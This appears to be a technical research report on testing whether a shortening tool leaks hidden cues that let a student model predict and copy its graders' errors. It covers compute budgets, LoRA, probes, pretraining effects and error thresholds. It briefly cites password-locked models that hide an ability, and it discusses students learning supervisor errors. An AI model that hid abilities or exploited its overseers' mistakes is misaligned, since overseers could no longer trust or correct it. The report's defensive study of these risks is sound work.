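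The controls take more compute than the test they support. The earlier test sheet requires at least 46 training runs, most of them with shuffled or planted cues. At 14,000 training answers each, these runs take about 290 GPU-hours, while the copy that produces the main result takes 6.3. A run matched to the student's data takes about as much compute as training the student, since the model size and number of tokens are the same.

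Training the copy to reason adds much more compute. If it learns by reinforcement, with 16 attempts at each of the 10,000 examples and 2,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt, one pass takes about 120 GPU-hours. This estimate assumes about two operations per weight to generate a token and six to train on it. The true figure is probably higher, because generation tends to use GPUs less efficiently. The copy's score is also noisier, since its answer can change from one attempt to the next. In an example by Miller with yes/no scores, averaging four attempts per question halves the variance of the final score, and averaging more can reduce it by at most two thirds in total.

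### Training fewer weights with LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the cost by leaving the original weights unchanged. For each weight matrix W, the developer trains two thin matrices, A and B, and the model uses

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed scale. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains 67 million weights. With a *rank* of 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the developer trains only 262,000. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) calculates that this takes slightly more than two thirds of the operations of full fine-tuning, so the example run would take about 3 GPU-hours. It also takes far less memory, because the optimiser only has to keep track of the added weights.

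Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, trying many learning rates for each. LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning from the same data when the researchers applied it to every layer and the added weights had enough capacity for the dataset. Applying it only to the attention layers worked worse, even with as many trainable weights. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Large batches hurt LoRA's performance more than they hurt full fine-tuning's.

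A LoRA adapter should rarely lack the capacity to learn cue prediction. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained models on random sequences and found that LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight on a small model, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5 models, rank-1 LoRA stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million trainable weights, which is enough to store about 6 million bits. A million yes/no labels contain at most 1 million bits. Tasks that teach a model to write text contain much more information per example, and in a test by the AI company Baseten, ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples.

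A badly chosen learning rate is a more likely cause of failure. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models to recognise unsafe prompts, a classification task much like cue prediction. With standard learning rates and 15 random seeds for each method, full fine-tuning of their encoder reached 84.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts) and LoRA reached 82.6%. When they chose both learning rates with the same search, full fine-tuning reached 84.1% and LoRA 84.4%. The best rate for LoRA was a quarter of the standard one. At five times the standard rate, LoRA's accuracy on validation data was 68.0%.

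A developer can probably use the original LoRA and ignore the many variants meant to improve on it. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared nine variants with the original on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Once each method had a suitable learning rate, the best results were within 1–2% of each other. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) identifies a LoRA setup whose best learning rate is also the best for full fine-tuning, so the developer could search for the rate with that setup and then use it for full fine-tuning.

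Either method needs several random seeds. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), single runs on image models suggested that LoRA matched full fine-tuning only on larger models, but the pattern disappeared with three runs per condition. For the leakage test, the developer should use validation data to choose the copy with the best seed and learning rate, then score that copy on the test data. Averaging in the failed runs would make the ceiling too low.

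Alderete and colleagues also raised LoRA's accuracy from 78.7% to 82.7% by training a decoder (a model that generates text) to give a one-sentence reason after its verdict. Training it to write a fixed sentence of the same length did not help. Some of the gain may be due to a poor learning rate in the version without reasons, because halving that rate raised the version's accuracy by 1.7 points. A developer could try this by having another model write a reason for each cue label, such as "long: it names six steps and explains none". The copy would give its guess before the reason, so the developer could score the guess in the same way as before.

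LoRA is good enough for finding leaks, choosing settings and running most of the controls. But if the student's own training will change all its weights, a null result should be based on at least one copy trained the same way. The evidence that LoRA and full fine-tuning are equivalent comes from average performance on ordinary tasks, and they may differ in how well they pick up a faint trace of a hidden cue.

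### Probes and smaller models

Training a probe on the student's frozen hidden states takes even less compute. The student reads each of the 10,000 examples once, which takes about half a GPU-hour, and the developer saves the hidden states. Each probe then takes seconds to train, so the developer can test dozens of cues and run hundreds of shuffled controls. But Elazar and Goldberg's experiments showed that a probe can miss much of what fine-tuning would find, so a null result from a probe cannot replace one from a fine-tuned copy.

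Testing smaller models from the student's family also takes little compute, since an 8-billion-parameter model needs about a ninth as much compute to train as the 70-billion one. If a small model can find the cue, the input leaks it. If scores rise steadily from 1 billion to 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, the student will probably score higher still, though extending a straight line through three points is a poor way to estimate the student's maximum score. If all three models score zero, the student may still be able to find the cue.

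Lin and colleagues also found extrapolation unreliable. They tried to predict a model's performance after fine-tuning on a full dataset from its size, its performance before fine-tuning, or its performance after training on a small subset. All three were poor guides, and some predictions were negatively correlated with the results. Their models came from many families, so size may be a better guide within one family. Small models are more useful for preparation, such as finding mistakes in the data split or checking how much data a planted cue needs.

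### A staged plan

The grading company should start with the method that needs the least compute, since even that method can show that the input leaks, and run the next one only if it finds nothing. The figures below are for 10,000 training examples unless the table gives another number.

| Stage | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the final word count, the question and the full input | Minutes on an ordinary computer |
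| BERT-sized classifier | Minutes on one GPU |
| Probes on the student's frozen hidden states | 0.5 GPU-hours |
| LoRA copy with five learning rates | 15 GPU-hours |
| Twenty LoRA copies with shuffled or planted cues | 60 GPU-hours |
| Full fine-tuning on doubling amounts of data, three seeds | Up to 27 GPU-hours |
| Full fine-tuning on a million examples | 450 GPU-hours per run |

A company that finds a leak at an early stage can change its shortening tool and start again. It needs the later stages only if it is willing to accept a small leak, because a method that uses more data or compute could find a larger leak than the early stage did.

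Running several stages also raises the chance of a false alarm. If six independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 26%. The company should therefore set aside some questions at the start and use them only to confirm a leak that an earlier stage appears to have found.

The last stage is worth running when the student will train on far more data than the earlier copies did and the learning curve has not clearly levelled off. A company that can't afford it could instead make the student's training set no larger than the largest one used for a copy.

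## Whether learning during pretraining recovers more

Even a copy trained on a million cue labels sees them only after *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict a huge amount of text. If models learn some things better at that stage, fine-tuning a copy could set the ceiling too low. This could happen in three ways:

- Pretraining may store knowledge about the cue that later fine-tuning can't reach.
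- A student that met the supervisor's labels during pretraining may learn the cue better than a copy that meets cue labels afterwards.
- Pretraining on far more text by the same authors or sources may teach features that a short fine-tuning run can't.

The best controlled evidence comes from a different task, which is recalling facts about invented people.

### Facts that fine-tuning could not reach

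Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, using about 50 templates for each sentence, and trained small language models from scratch on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people, such as where a named person was born, and tested them on questions about the other half, which the models could answer only by recalling the biographies.

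| Biographies in pretraining | When the model saw the questions | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| One version of each | Fine-tuning | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same sentence order | Fine-tuning | 41% |
| One wording, five sentence orders | Fine-tuning | 70% |
| Five versions, varied in wording and order | Fine-tuning | 96.6% |
| One version of each | Pretraining | 86.6% |

The model in the first row had been trained on every biography hundreds of times and could reproduce them almost perfectly. Fine-tuning also taught it nearly all the answers about the first half of the people, but this didn't help it with the second half. A model more than five times as large did no better, and neither did any fine-tuning setting the researchers tried.

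To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each fact from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. With one version of the biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to almost 100%. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences, such as those giving the birth date and university, rather than to the person's name. A question supplies only the name, so the model couldn't recall the employer. Its accuracy was highest, at 33%, on birth dates, which always came straight after the name.

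With five varied versions, the probes could predict all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the model had read the name. No particular sentence reliably came before the employer any more, so the name was the best predictor of it.

Large students train on much more varied text than these models did, and variety in only part of the text may be enough. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people to the training data, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the new people. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies hadn't changed. Adding general text from encyclopedias and books did not have this effect.

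Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that models can use facts they learned by pure repetition. They taught already pretrained models invented facts in one fixed form, a name followed by a meaningless token and the answer. They then fine-tuned the models on half the facts, with a normal question in place of the token. One pass of this fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters from 36% to 76%. All eight models in the study improved substantially. More repetition in the first stage also helped. On one set of facts, accuracy on newly worded questions was 35% when the model had seen each fact three times and 98% after 20 times.

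The two studies are compatible if the problem is what the model associates a fact with. In Wu and colleagues' data, only the name and the token came before the answer, so the model had no other facts to associate the answer with.

Training can recover knowledge that a model never shows in its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book. They also trained a linear classifier on the models' hidden states to tell right answers from wrong ones, using about 2,000 other questions. By their measure, which counts how often a right answer ranks above a wrong one, the classifier found 40% more knowledge on average than the models' own output probabilities. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.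 This suggests that a modest number of labels can bring out a lot of knowledge that a model's answers don't show.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that password-locked models that hid an ability from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. These models had only 18 million parameters and applied simple functions to strings of digits. If cue prediction behaves the same way, a copy trained on 10,000 labels might need 20,000 to 40,000, and the learning curve should show this.

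### Recalling a fact and reading a trace

The biography experiments are an imperfect guide to the leakage test because they test recall of facts that are not in the input. One person's employer can't be predicted from another's, so fine-tuning on half the people could only teach the model how to look facts up. In the leakage test, the signs that an answer used to be long, such as density, recur across answers, so a copy can learn them from its cue labels even if it can't retrieve anything that pretraining stored about length.

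In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text, about 20 times as many as in the example run for the leakage test, the models still knew less about the subject than a model trained on unfiltered data. Yet the filtered models did well on questions about the subject when their input included the passage with the answer. So a short run may be unable to replace missing background knowledge, but a model can still use information in its input even when it knows little about the subject.

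Detecting a faint trace may require both knowing the subject and connecting that knowledge to the cue. To judge that a 100-word answer about mortgages was once much longer, it helps to know how much there is to say about mortgages. The copy has this knowledge if the student does, because they start from the same weights. Fine-tuning then has to connect it to the words "long" and "short", and that step failed in the biography experiments.

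Sometimes recovering the cue does depend on recall. If the company took its answers from a public forum, the student may have read the originals in pretraining, along with the authors' names. It might then recognise a shortened answer and remember who wrote it. A copy could fail to learn this for the same reason the biography models failed, since each answer has its own author to look up. The company should search the pretraining data for the original answers, if it can, and leave out any it finds. It could also write new answers for the student's training.

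### Meeting the supervisor's labels during pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into pretraining, and accuracy on the other half rose from 9.7% to 86.6% (last row of the biography table). The model first learned the answers to the questions it saw, then used them to organise what it was learning from the biographies. This is the strongest evidence that the timing of labels matters. But the training data had four questions for every biography, and accuracy rose with the share of questions, whereas a company's grades would be a tiny part of a normal pretraining set.

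DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, used more realistic proportions in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). Its researchers pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Some models trained only on general web text. For others, up to 5% of the tokens came from a specialised collection of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the specialised text until its loss on new examples stopped falling. Early exposure lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. On proofs, a model with early exposure outperformed one three times its size without it.

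The researchers attribute the advantage to less overfitting. During fine-tuning, loss on new text began to rise after about five passes through the specialised data. During pretraining, the surrounding general text kept the model from memorising the specialised data, even after more than 30 repetitions. A copy that makes several passes through a few thousand cue labels also risks overfitting. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data did not remove the advantage of early exposure, so it would probably not remove the copy's disadvantage either. The size of that disadvantage is unclear, because a 2% lower loss on music notation can't be converted into bits of information about an answer's length.

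Long pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared saved versions of a model with 1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. A model with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline over the same range.

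In models with only 30 million parameters, extended pretraining eventually worsened results on two classification tasks, even with the best learning rate for each model. The copy also has to learn a classification task, but the longest of these pretraining runs used over 4,000 tokens per parameter. A student with 70 billion parameters would need about 300 trillion tokens to match that.

Pretraining settings also affect how well a model learns during fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports on nine 1-billion-parameter models pretrained with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. At each learning rate, models with more weight decay did better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, and the best model before fine-tuning was not always the best afterwards. If the student is hard to fine-tune, its copy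 will be too, and the student will have trouble learning the cue from grades during its own fine-tuning. The comparison between the student and its copy becomes unfair only when the student learned from grades in pretraining, before it became hard to change.

A developer can avoid most of this problem by using the second copy described earlier, made from a student already trained on the grades. The problem is harder to avoid when the developer wants to know in advance whether it can safely put grades into the next model's pretraining data, because any copy it can make today comes from a model that was trained on them too late or not at all.

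### More text by the same authors

Pretraining gives language models a lot of practice at telling writers apart. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes a 2024 study in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model picked the right author from ten about 85% of the time, on film reviews and blog posts. The model had one example of each author's writing and no extra training. *LLM one-shot style transfer for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) also builds a method on what base models learn in pretraining, without training on labelled authors.

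Models can also recognise some writers without being given other samples of their work. According to *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named the journalist Kelsey Piper as the most likely author of an unpublished essay after she gave it 125 words of the text. She reported that it could also identify her from her high school writing. Piper has published a great deal, so her case is weak evidence about annotators whose writing is not online. *Truesight* proposes a benchmark of this ability with separate test sets for recognising a familiar author and for working out a stranger's traits. A company could likewise score the copy separately on writers who are well represented in the pretraining data and writers who are not.

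A model that lacks the relevant pretraining can have trouble making fine distinctions. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Linear probes on these models could still tell medical words from other words almost as well as probes on normal models, but they had trouble telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Similarly, a model pretrained on little chatbot text might be able to tell chatbots from people but not one chatbot from another. Rathi and Radford's probes read frozen hidden states, so fine-tuning might have closed some of the gap.

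However, more pretraining text on a subject does not always help much. Rathi and Radford also built classifiers to detect medical words. When they made medical papers half of the pretraining data for the underlying models, F1 went from 0.830 to 0.834 on one test set and from 0.880 to 0.877 on another. Nearly doubling the size of those models then raised the scores to 0.844 and 0.885.

For the leakage test, this matters mainly when the fine-tuned model is not a copy of the student. A model that starts from the student's weights benefits from all the text the student was trained on. A smaller or older model may lack features that the student has, and no reasonable number of cue labels would supply them.

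### Teaching the cue directly or through grades

The copy could learn too little, but it could also learn more than the student ever would, because its labels state the length directly while the student receives only grades.

Suppose that, among poor answers, dense text is 10 percentage points more likely to have come from a long original. In the earlier example, graders marked 80% of the long poor answers as good and 5% of the short ones. Dense text is then only 7.5 points more likely to get a good mark, if density affects grades only through length. The number of labels it takes to notice a difference grows with one over the square of its size, so each cue label is worth roughly

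g(1 − g) / (c(1 − c)b²) grades,

where c is the share of answers that were long, g is the share that got a good mark, and b is the difference in that share between long and short answers. With c at 0.3, g at 0.275 and b at 0.75, a cue label is worth 1.7 grades, close to the earlier crude estimate of two.

The ratio changes quickly if the graders are less biased. If they marked 15% of the long poor answers as good and 5% of the short ones, one cue label would provide as much information about length as 35 grades. A student with 500,000 grades for poor answers would then learn roughly as much about length as a copy with 14,000 cue labels. A copy with more labels than that could find traces that the student would miss.

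The student also has less reason to look for the withheld cues. Most of what it can gain from the grades comes from learning to judge quality, and larger students have tended to copy fewer of their supervisors' errors. But the gap between copy and student could be small if pretraining has already taught both to recognise condensed text. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, a single example taught a model what its meaningless token stood for, and accuracy on newly worded questions reached about 75%. A student that can already recognise condensed text might likewise need few grades to start using that ability.

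An overestimate is less dangerous than an underestimate because it would not make the company trust a shortening tool that leaks. It may lead the company to improve a tool that was already good enough, or to give up on withholding a cue when withholding it would have worked.

Whether the copy's head start outweighs the disadvantage of learning late is an empirical question, and nobody has published the numbers to settle it.

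### An experiment to measure the difference

Researchers could measure both effects by training small models from scratch. They would start with ordinary web text and a large set of shortened answers, and record how long each answer was originally. They would then pretrain three kinds of model that differ only in what they learn about the answers:

| Labels in pretraining | Training afterwards | What the score measures |
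|---|---|---|
| Topic of each answer | Fine-tuning on cue labels | What the copy finds in the current test |
| Original length | None | What a model finds if it learns the cue early |
| Original length | Fine-tuning on the same cue labels | Whether a second round adds anything |
| Grades from a biased supervisor | None | What a student picks up indirectly |
| Grades from a biased supervisor | Fine-tuning on cue labels | What a copy of that student finds |

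The topic labels make the first model as familiar with questions about the answers as the others are. Without the labels, the early models might do better only because they have learned the format. All the models should be pretrained on the same shortened answers, and the test answers should come from questions that don't appear in the training data.

The supervisor would be a simple program that grades by true quality but favours long answers to a known degree. The researchers would test what the student in the fourth row learned about length by giving it poor answers and using the probability it assigns to a good mark as a prediction of length. They could then correct the prediction's confidence using validation data and score it in bits, as they would the copy's prediction.

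Comparing the last two rows tests whether the copy's score is a ceiling. It is not a ceiling if a student's grades contain more information about length than its own fine-tuned copy recovers. The difference between the first two rows shows how much learning the cue late lowers the copy's score. Repeating the fine-tuning with more cue labels would show whether extra data makes up that difference.

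The answers should contain planted cues of the kinds described earlier, such as the number of points or a combination of features. Another cue should require recall. The pretraining data would include some original answers with their authors' names, and the model would have to name the author of a shortened version. If the biography results carry over to cues, late learning should reduce recovery most for this cue.

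The experiment would not need much compute. With 20 tokens of pretraining per parameter, and the same assumptions about hardware as before, the runs would take:

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | GPU-hours per model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 6 billion | 7.5 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 83 |

Pretraining three kinds of model in three sizes, with three random seeds each, takes about 825 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning adds little to that. If the researchers use 20,000 labelled answers of 200 tokens each and repeat them ten times, the labelled text makes up 2% of the smallest model's pretraining data and 0.2% of the largest's. Both shares are within the range that *The Finetuner's Fallacy* covers. That study also found that small datasets work better when they are added late in pretraining, so the researchers should try introducing the labelled text at more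 than one point.

Springer and colleagues saw fine-tuning get harder in a 1-billion-parameter model but not in a larger one, so small models may exaggerate the problem. The trend across sizes is more informative than any single result. If early learners scored 0.10 bits and late learners 0.08 at every size, a developer could reasonably raise the copy's ceiling by a quarter. If the difference shrank as models grew, a large student would probably need a smaller correction.

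## From a predictable cue to a predictable supervisor error

The copy's score measures how well a student could recover the cue, but recovering the cue does harm only if it helps the student predict the supervisor's errors. To judge that harm, the developer needs to know how often the supervisor errs with and without the cue, and how confident the copy is about each answer.

### When the wrong label becomes the better prediction

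In a hypothetical set of poor answers, half were originally long. The graders wrongly mark 60% of the long answers and 5% of the short ones as good. A student that can judge quality but has no information about original length should give each answer a 32.5% chance of being wrongly marked. The most likely mark is therefore "poor", which is correct.

Now suppose the text leads the student to believe, with probability p, that an answer was long. The chance that the graders marked it wrongly is

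0.05 + 0.55p.

This passes one half when p is about 82%. Above that point, "good" is the better prediction of the graders' mark, and training on the grades rewards the student for giving it. If e₁ is the supervisor's error rate with the cue and e₀ the rate without it, the threshold is

p* = (0.5 − e₀) / (e₁ − e₀).

If the graders were wrong about 80% of the long answers, the threshold would be 60%. If they were wrong about fewer than half of them, there would be no threshold, and "poor" would be the best prediction even if the student could identify every long answer.

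Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, call label errors "class-preserving" if the most likely noisy label matches the most likely true label at every input. In their example, the condition fails if wolves are more likely to be labelled as dogs than as wolves. The graders' errors fail it for long poor answers if the student sees the length. Hiding the length makes the errors meet the condition, unless the length can still be inferred from the text with more than 82% confidence.

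The copy's average accuracy can't show whether that happens:

| How the copy predicts length | Accuracy | Score (bits) | Poor answers for which "good" is the better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% confidence in every guess | 75% | 0.19 | None |
| Certain about one answer in five, 50–50 on the rest | 60% | 0.20 | 10% |
| 80% confidence in every guess | 80% | 0.28 | None |
| 85% confidence in every guess | 85% | 0.39 | 50% |

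The copy in the second row has the lowest accuracy, yet its leak is more harmful than those in the first and third rows. The score in bits doesn't separate the first two rows either. In the last row, a student that always chose the likelier mark would give half the poor answers the wrong mark, while the graders did so for only 32.5%.

The developer should report the distribution of the copy's confidence, such as the share of answers it calls long with more than 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% confidence. The developer should also check calibration separately at the top of the range, because confidence can be accurate on average but wrong there. If the copy is more than 82% confident that each of 200 answers is long, the developer should count how many of them are.

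A student won't necessarily switch as soon as it passes the threshold. At 85% confidence, the graders are wrong 51.75% of the time, and reliably distinguishing that rate from an even split would take about 6,400 grades. A pretrained student that already leans towards the right mark may keep giving it.

Confidence just below the threshold can still cause trouble. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied errors whose probability depends on the input but not on the true label. As with purely random errors, the rule that best fits the noisy labels is still the best rule for the true ones if that probability is below one half everywhere. For a student that falls short of the best rule, they prove that

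excess true errors ≤ excess disagreements with the labels / (1 − 2ρ),

where ρ is the highest error probability at any input. With no leakage, ρ is 0.325, and a student one percentage point short of the best possible agreement with the graders makes at most 2.9 points more true errors than the best rule. If the student can be 80% sure that an answer was long, ρ is 0.49 and the limit rises to 50 points. That is a worst case, but it means that a leak below the threshold can make the student much more sensitive to imperfect training.

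### Students that match probabilities

The threshold applies to a student that gives only the most likely mark. But standard training teaches a model to match the probability of each mark, and if a company uses those probabilities to rank answers or to reward a chatbot for good ones, a weak leak matters too. For example, if the student gives a 60% chance that one poor answer was long and a 60% chance that another was short, it gives the first a 38% chance of being marked good and the second a 27% chance. It therefore ranks the first higher, although the two are equally poor.

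Menon and colleagues also show that one half is the only cut-off that this kind of error leaves unchanged. If the company accepts every answer that the student gives at least a 40% chance of being good, it starts accepting poor answers once the student gives them a 64% chance of having been long.

The linear students that Li and Cai analyse are of this type. In their main case, the student fully inherits the supervisor errors it can represent and filters out the rest, regardless of their size. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 when the largest errors lie outside what it can represent and 6 when they don't.

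A student can represent a withheld cue only to the extent that it can predict the cue from its input. Suppose a student in the grading example predicts length with confidence p in every guess and has enough grades to learn from. It then inherits a share (2p − 1)² of the variation in errors that length causes, which is 4% at 60% confidence, 25% at 75% and 64% at 90%. The student also inherits the graders' average error of 32.5%, but this raises the probability of "good" equally for all poor answers, so it doesn't change their order.

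The same graders can therefore be good supervisors for one student and bad ones for another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports a similar pattern in real language models. Students gained less from training when their mistakes were already more similar to their supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy. They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A company that uses a model as the supervisor and upgrades both it and the student may therefore find that the student corrects fewer errors than before.

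Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data can't show whether training on a supervisor's labels will help. They construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisor labels and trained students, but different true answers. A student trained on one supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor in the first situation and does worse than it in the second. Distinguishing the two situations requires correct labels, and in their simulations it took about 100 to 750 of them, depending on the number of unrelated comparisons. All their experiments used synthetic data, and the theory doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a language model. But a leakage score also gives no information about the true answers, so the developer will need some trusted labels to act on it.

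### When length is predictable because quality is

A copy can predict an answer's original length well without any harmful leak. Suppose half of all answers are good, and 70% of the good ones were originally long, compared with 30% of the poor ones. Suppose also that a shortened answer still shows whether it is good but contains no other trace of its original length. The copy can then guess "long" for good answers and "short" for poor ones, which gives it 70% accuracy and a score of 0.12 bits.

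This doesn't help the student predict errors among the poor answers. Each has the same 30% chance of having been long, so the graders have a 21.5% chance of being wrong about each one, and "poor" remains the best prediction. The shortening tool could remove this signal only by hiding the quality of the answers, which the student has to learn.

Zhang and colleagues found that the difference in length between two Reddit comments carried 0.066 bits of information about which one got more votes, while the full text carried 0.117 bits. Voters may have been biased towards length, or the longer comments may have been better. Data on people's preferences can't separate these two explanations.

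To subtract what quality explains, the developer can reuse the conditional score that separated the answer's clues to length from the question's, replacing the question with the true label. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced this measure, known as *conditional usable information*. The developer trains two copies to predict length. One gets only the true label, with a placeholder for the answer, and the other gets both the label and the answer. The score is the difference between their log losses. In the example it is zero, because the answer doesn't help predict length once the copy has the true label.

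It's important to give both copies the true label. Subtracting the 0.12 bits that quality explains from the ordinary copy's score would be simpler but can hide a leak. Suppose a copy judges quality only moderately well and gets 0.07 bits from that, plus 0.05 from the density of the text. Its score is 0.12, so the subtraction leaves zero. If the copy is told the quality, it doesn't have to judge it, and its score still includes what it gains from density.

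Hewitt and colleagues found this effect when they measured how much a language model's internal layers reveal about parts of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. For the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, subtraction gave 0.16 bits and conditioning gave 0.20 bits.

The method requires true labels for the answers used to train and test the copies. The graders' marks can't replace these labels, because the marks are themselves evidence of an answer's length. In the first example, a poor answer that the graders marked as good has a 92% chance of having been long, even if the text contains no trace of length. Experts could label a sample, or the company could use questions with known answers, if those questions resemble the rest.

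The developer should condition on the label the student is supposed to give, not on a finer measure of quality such as a mark out of 100. Some poor answers are nearly good, and these may have been longer than the very bad ones. If the student can recognise the nearly good ones, it can predict where the graders' errors fall, so the part of the score that comes from this difference in length reflects a real leak. Conditioning on the finer measure would remove that part from the score.

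If the developer has only a few hundred trusted labels, they can keep the ordinary copy and apply it to the trusted answers, separately for good and poor ones. After adjusting the copy's confidence within each group, they can check whether it still distinguishes long answers from short ones. This test may miss part of the leak because the copy never trained with the true labels, but a positive result is informative.

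### Cues that are predictable only together

As the earlier example of tidy spelling showed, separate tests of two cues can both score zero even when the student can predict the errors. A case with exact numbers shows how to detect this. Suppose graders mark answers with a tick. Half of the graders learned that a tick means "good" and half that it means "faulty", and the company assigns graders to answers at random. The software normally interprets each tick by the grader's own convention, but a bug makes it use the opposite one whenever an answer contains a table.

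The two hidden cues are the grader's convention and the software's. Each is equally likely to take either of its two values, whether or not the answer has a table, so a copy trained to predict either cue scores zero. But the two conventions differ exactly when the answer has a table, and the recorded label is then wrong. The student can see the tables, so if 30% of answers have one, it can learn to reverse its mark for exactly those answers.

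A copy that predicts both cues together would detect the problem. There are four possible combinations, and their entropy is 1.88 bits. Seeing whether there is a table narrows them to two equally likely ones, which leaves 1 bit, so the copy can score 0.88. A language model can do this by naming one cue and then the other, since

loss(A, B) = loss(A) + loss(B, given A).

All 0.88 bits come from the second cue. The table alone provides no information about the software's convention, but the table and the grader's convention together determine it.

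Joint prediction becomes difficult with many cues. Ten yes/no cues have 1,024 combinations, most of them too rare to learn from. A developer who suspects that mismatched conventions cause the errors can use "the conventions differ" as a cue, so that the copy has to predict only one yes/no label. But a developer who didn't know about the bug would have no reason to choose that cue, and might not have logged the software's convention at all.

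### Predicting the errors directly

To avoid having to choose the right cues, the developer can train a copy to predict the graders' errors directly. Experts mark a random sample of the answers, and the developer records where the graders disagreed with the experts. The developer then trains the copy to predict those disagreements from the student input. This would detect the tick problem even if nobody had logged either convention.

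The copy must not see the graders' marks. A capable model that sees an answer and its mark can grade the answer itself and flag any mark that differs from its own. It could then find most of the errors even if they were random and the student could not have predicted them.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use that extra information on purpose in *Trust Functions*. They trained a small network to predict whether a weak model's answer was correct from the model's hidden state at the end of the answer. Its AUC was 0.92 on general knowledge, 0.91 on chess puzzles and 0.83 to 0.84 on mathematics. For general knowledge and mathematics, they tested the network on a different benchmark from the one they trained it on. The network did worse when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. These results show that a supervisor's errors can be highly predictable,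 but not that the student could predict them, because the student doesn't see the supervisor's hidden states.

Error prediction needs the same correction for answer quality as length does. Suppose half of all answers are poor, and the graders make errors only on those, at a rate of 32.5%. A copy that recognises poor answers then scores 0.19 bits on errors even if no cue leaks. The developer should therefore give the copy the true label, or score it on good and poor answers separately. The most important check is whether the copy gives any answer an error probability above one half.

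The main drawback is that errors are a noisier target than cues. In the first example, even a student that knew the length of every poor answer would gain only 0.28 bits about the graders' errors. A copy with 75% confidence in every guess about length gains 0.19 bits on length but only 0.06 bits on errors. Expert labels are also expensive, so the copy will have fewer examples to learn this weaker signal from. A null result from a few thousand examples is weak evidence.

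The developer can combine the two kinds of test by training one copy on plentiful length records, sorting the answers by its confidence, and asking experts to mark some of those in the top group. If the graders are wrong about more than half of the poor answers in that group, the leak is strong enough to teach the student the wrong mark. About 200 poor answers are enough to tell an error rate of 60% from one of 50%. The developer could also start the error-predicting copy from the one that has learned to recognise length, so that it only has to learn from the expert labels how length relates to errors.

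### What to do about a leak

The most direct response is to rewrite the input. The developer should start with the answers that the copy identifies most confidently, since these do the most harm to a student that gives the most likely mark. If those answers share a phrase or layout, a small change to the shortening tool may be enough. If the copy relies on density, the tool could produce the same number of points for every answer. Heavier rewriting also removes evidence of quality, so experts should check that they can still tell good answers from poor ones.

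Random assignment works when the leak comes from how the company distributed the work, as with graders who each handled one subject. Random assignment makes errors harder to predict but does not reduce their number. If the software misread 30% of ticks at random, as many labels would be wrong as before, but the student could average the errors out. The developer should also check that the overall error rate is below one half in every group the student can recognise, because hiding the cue can't help where most labels are wrong.

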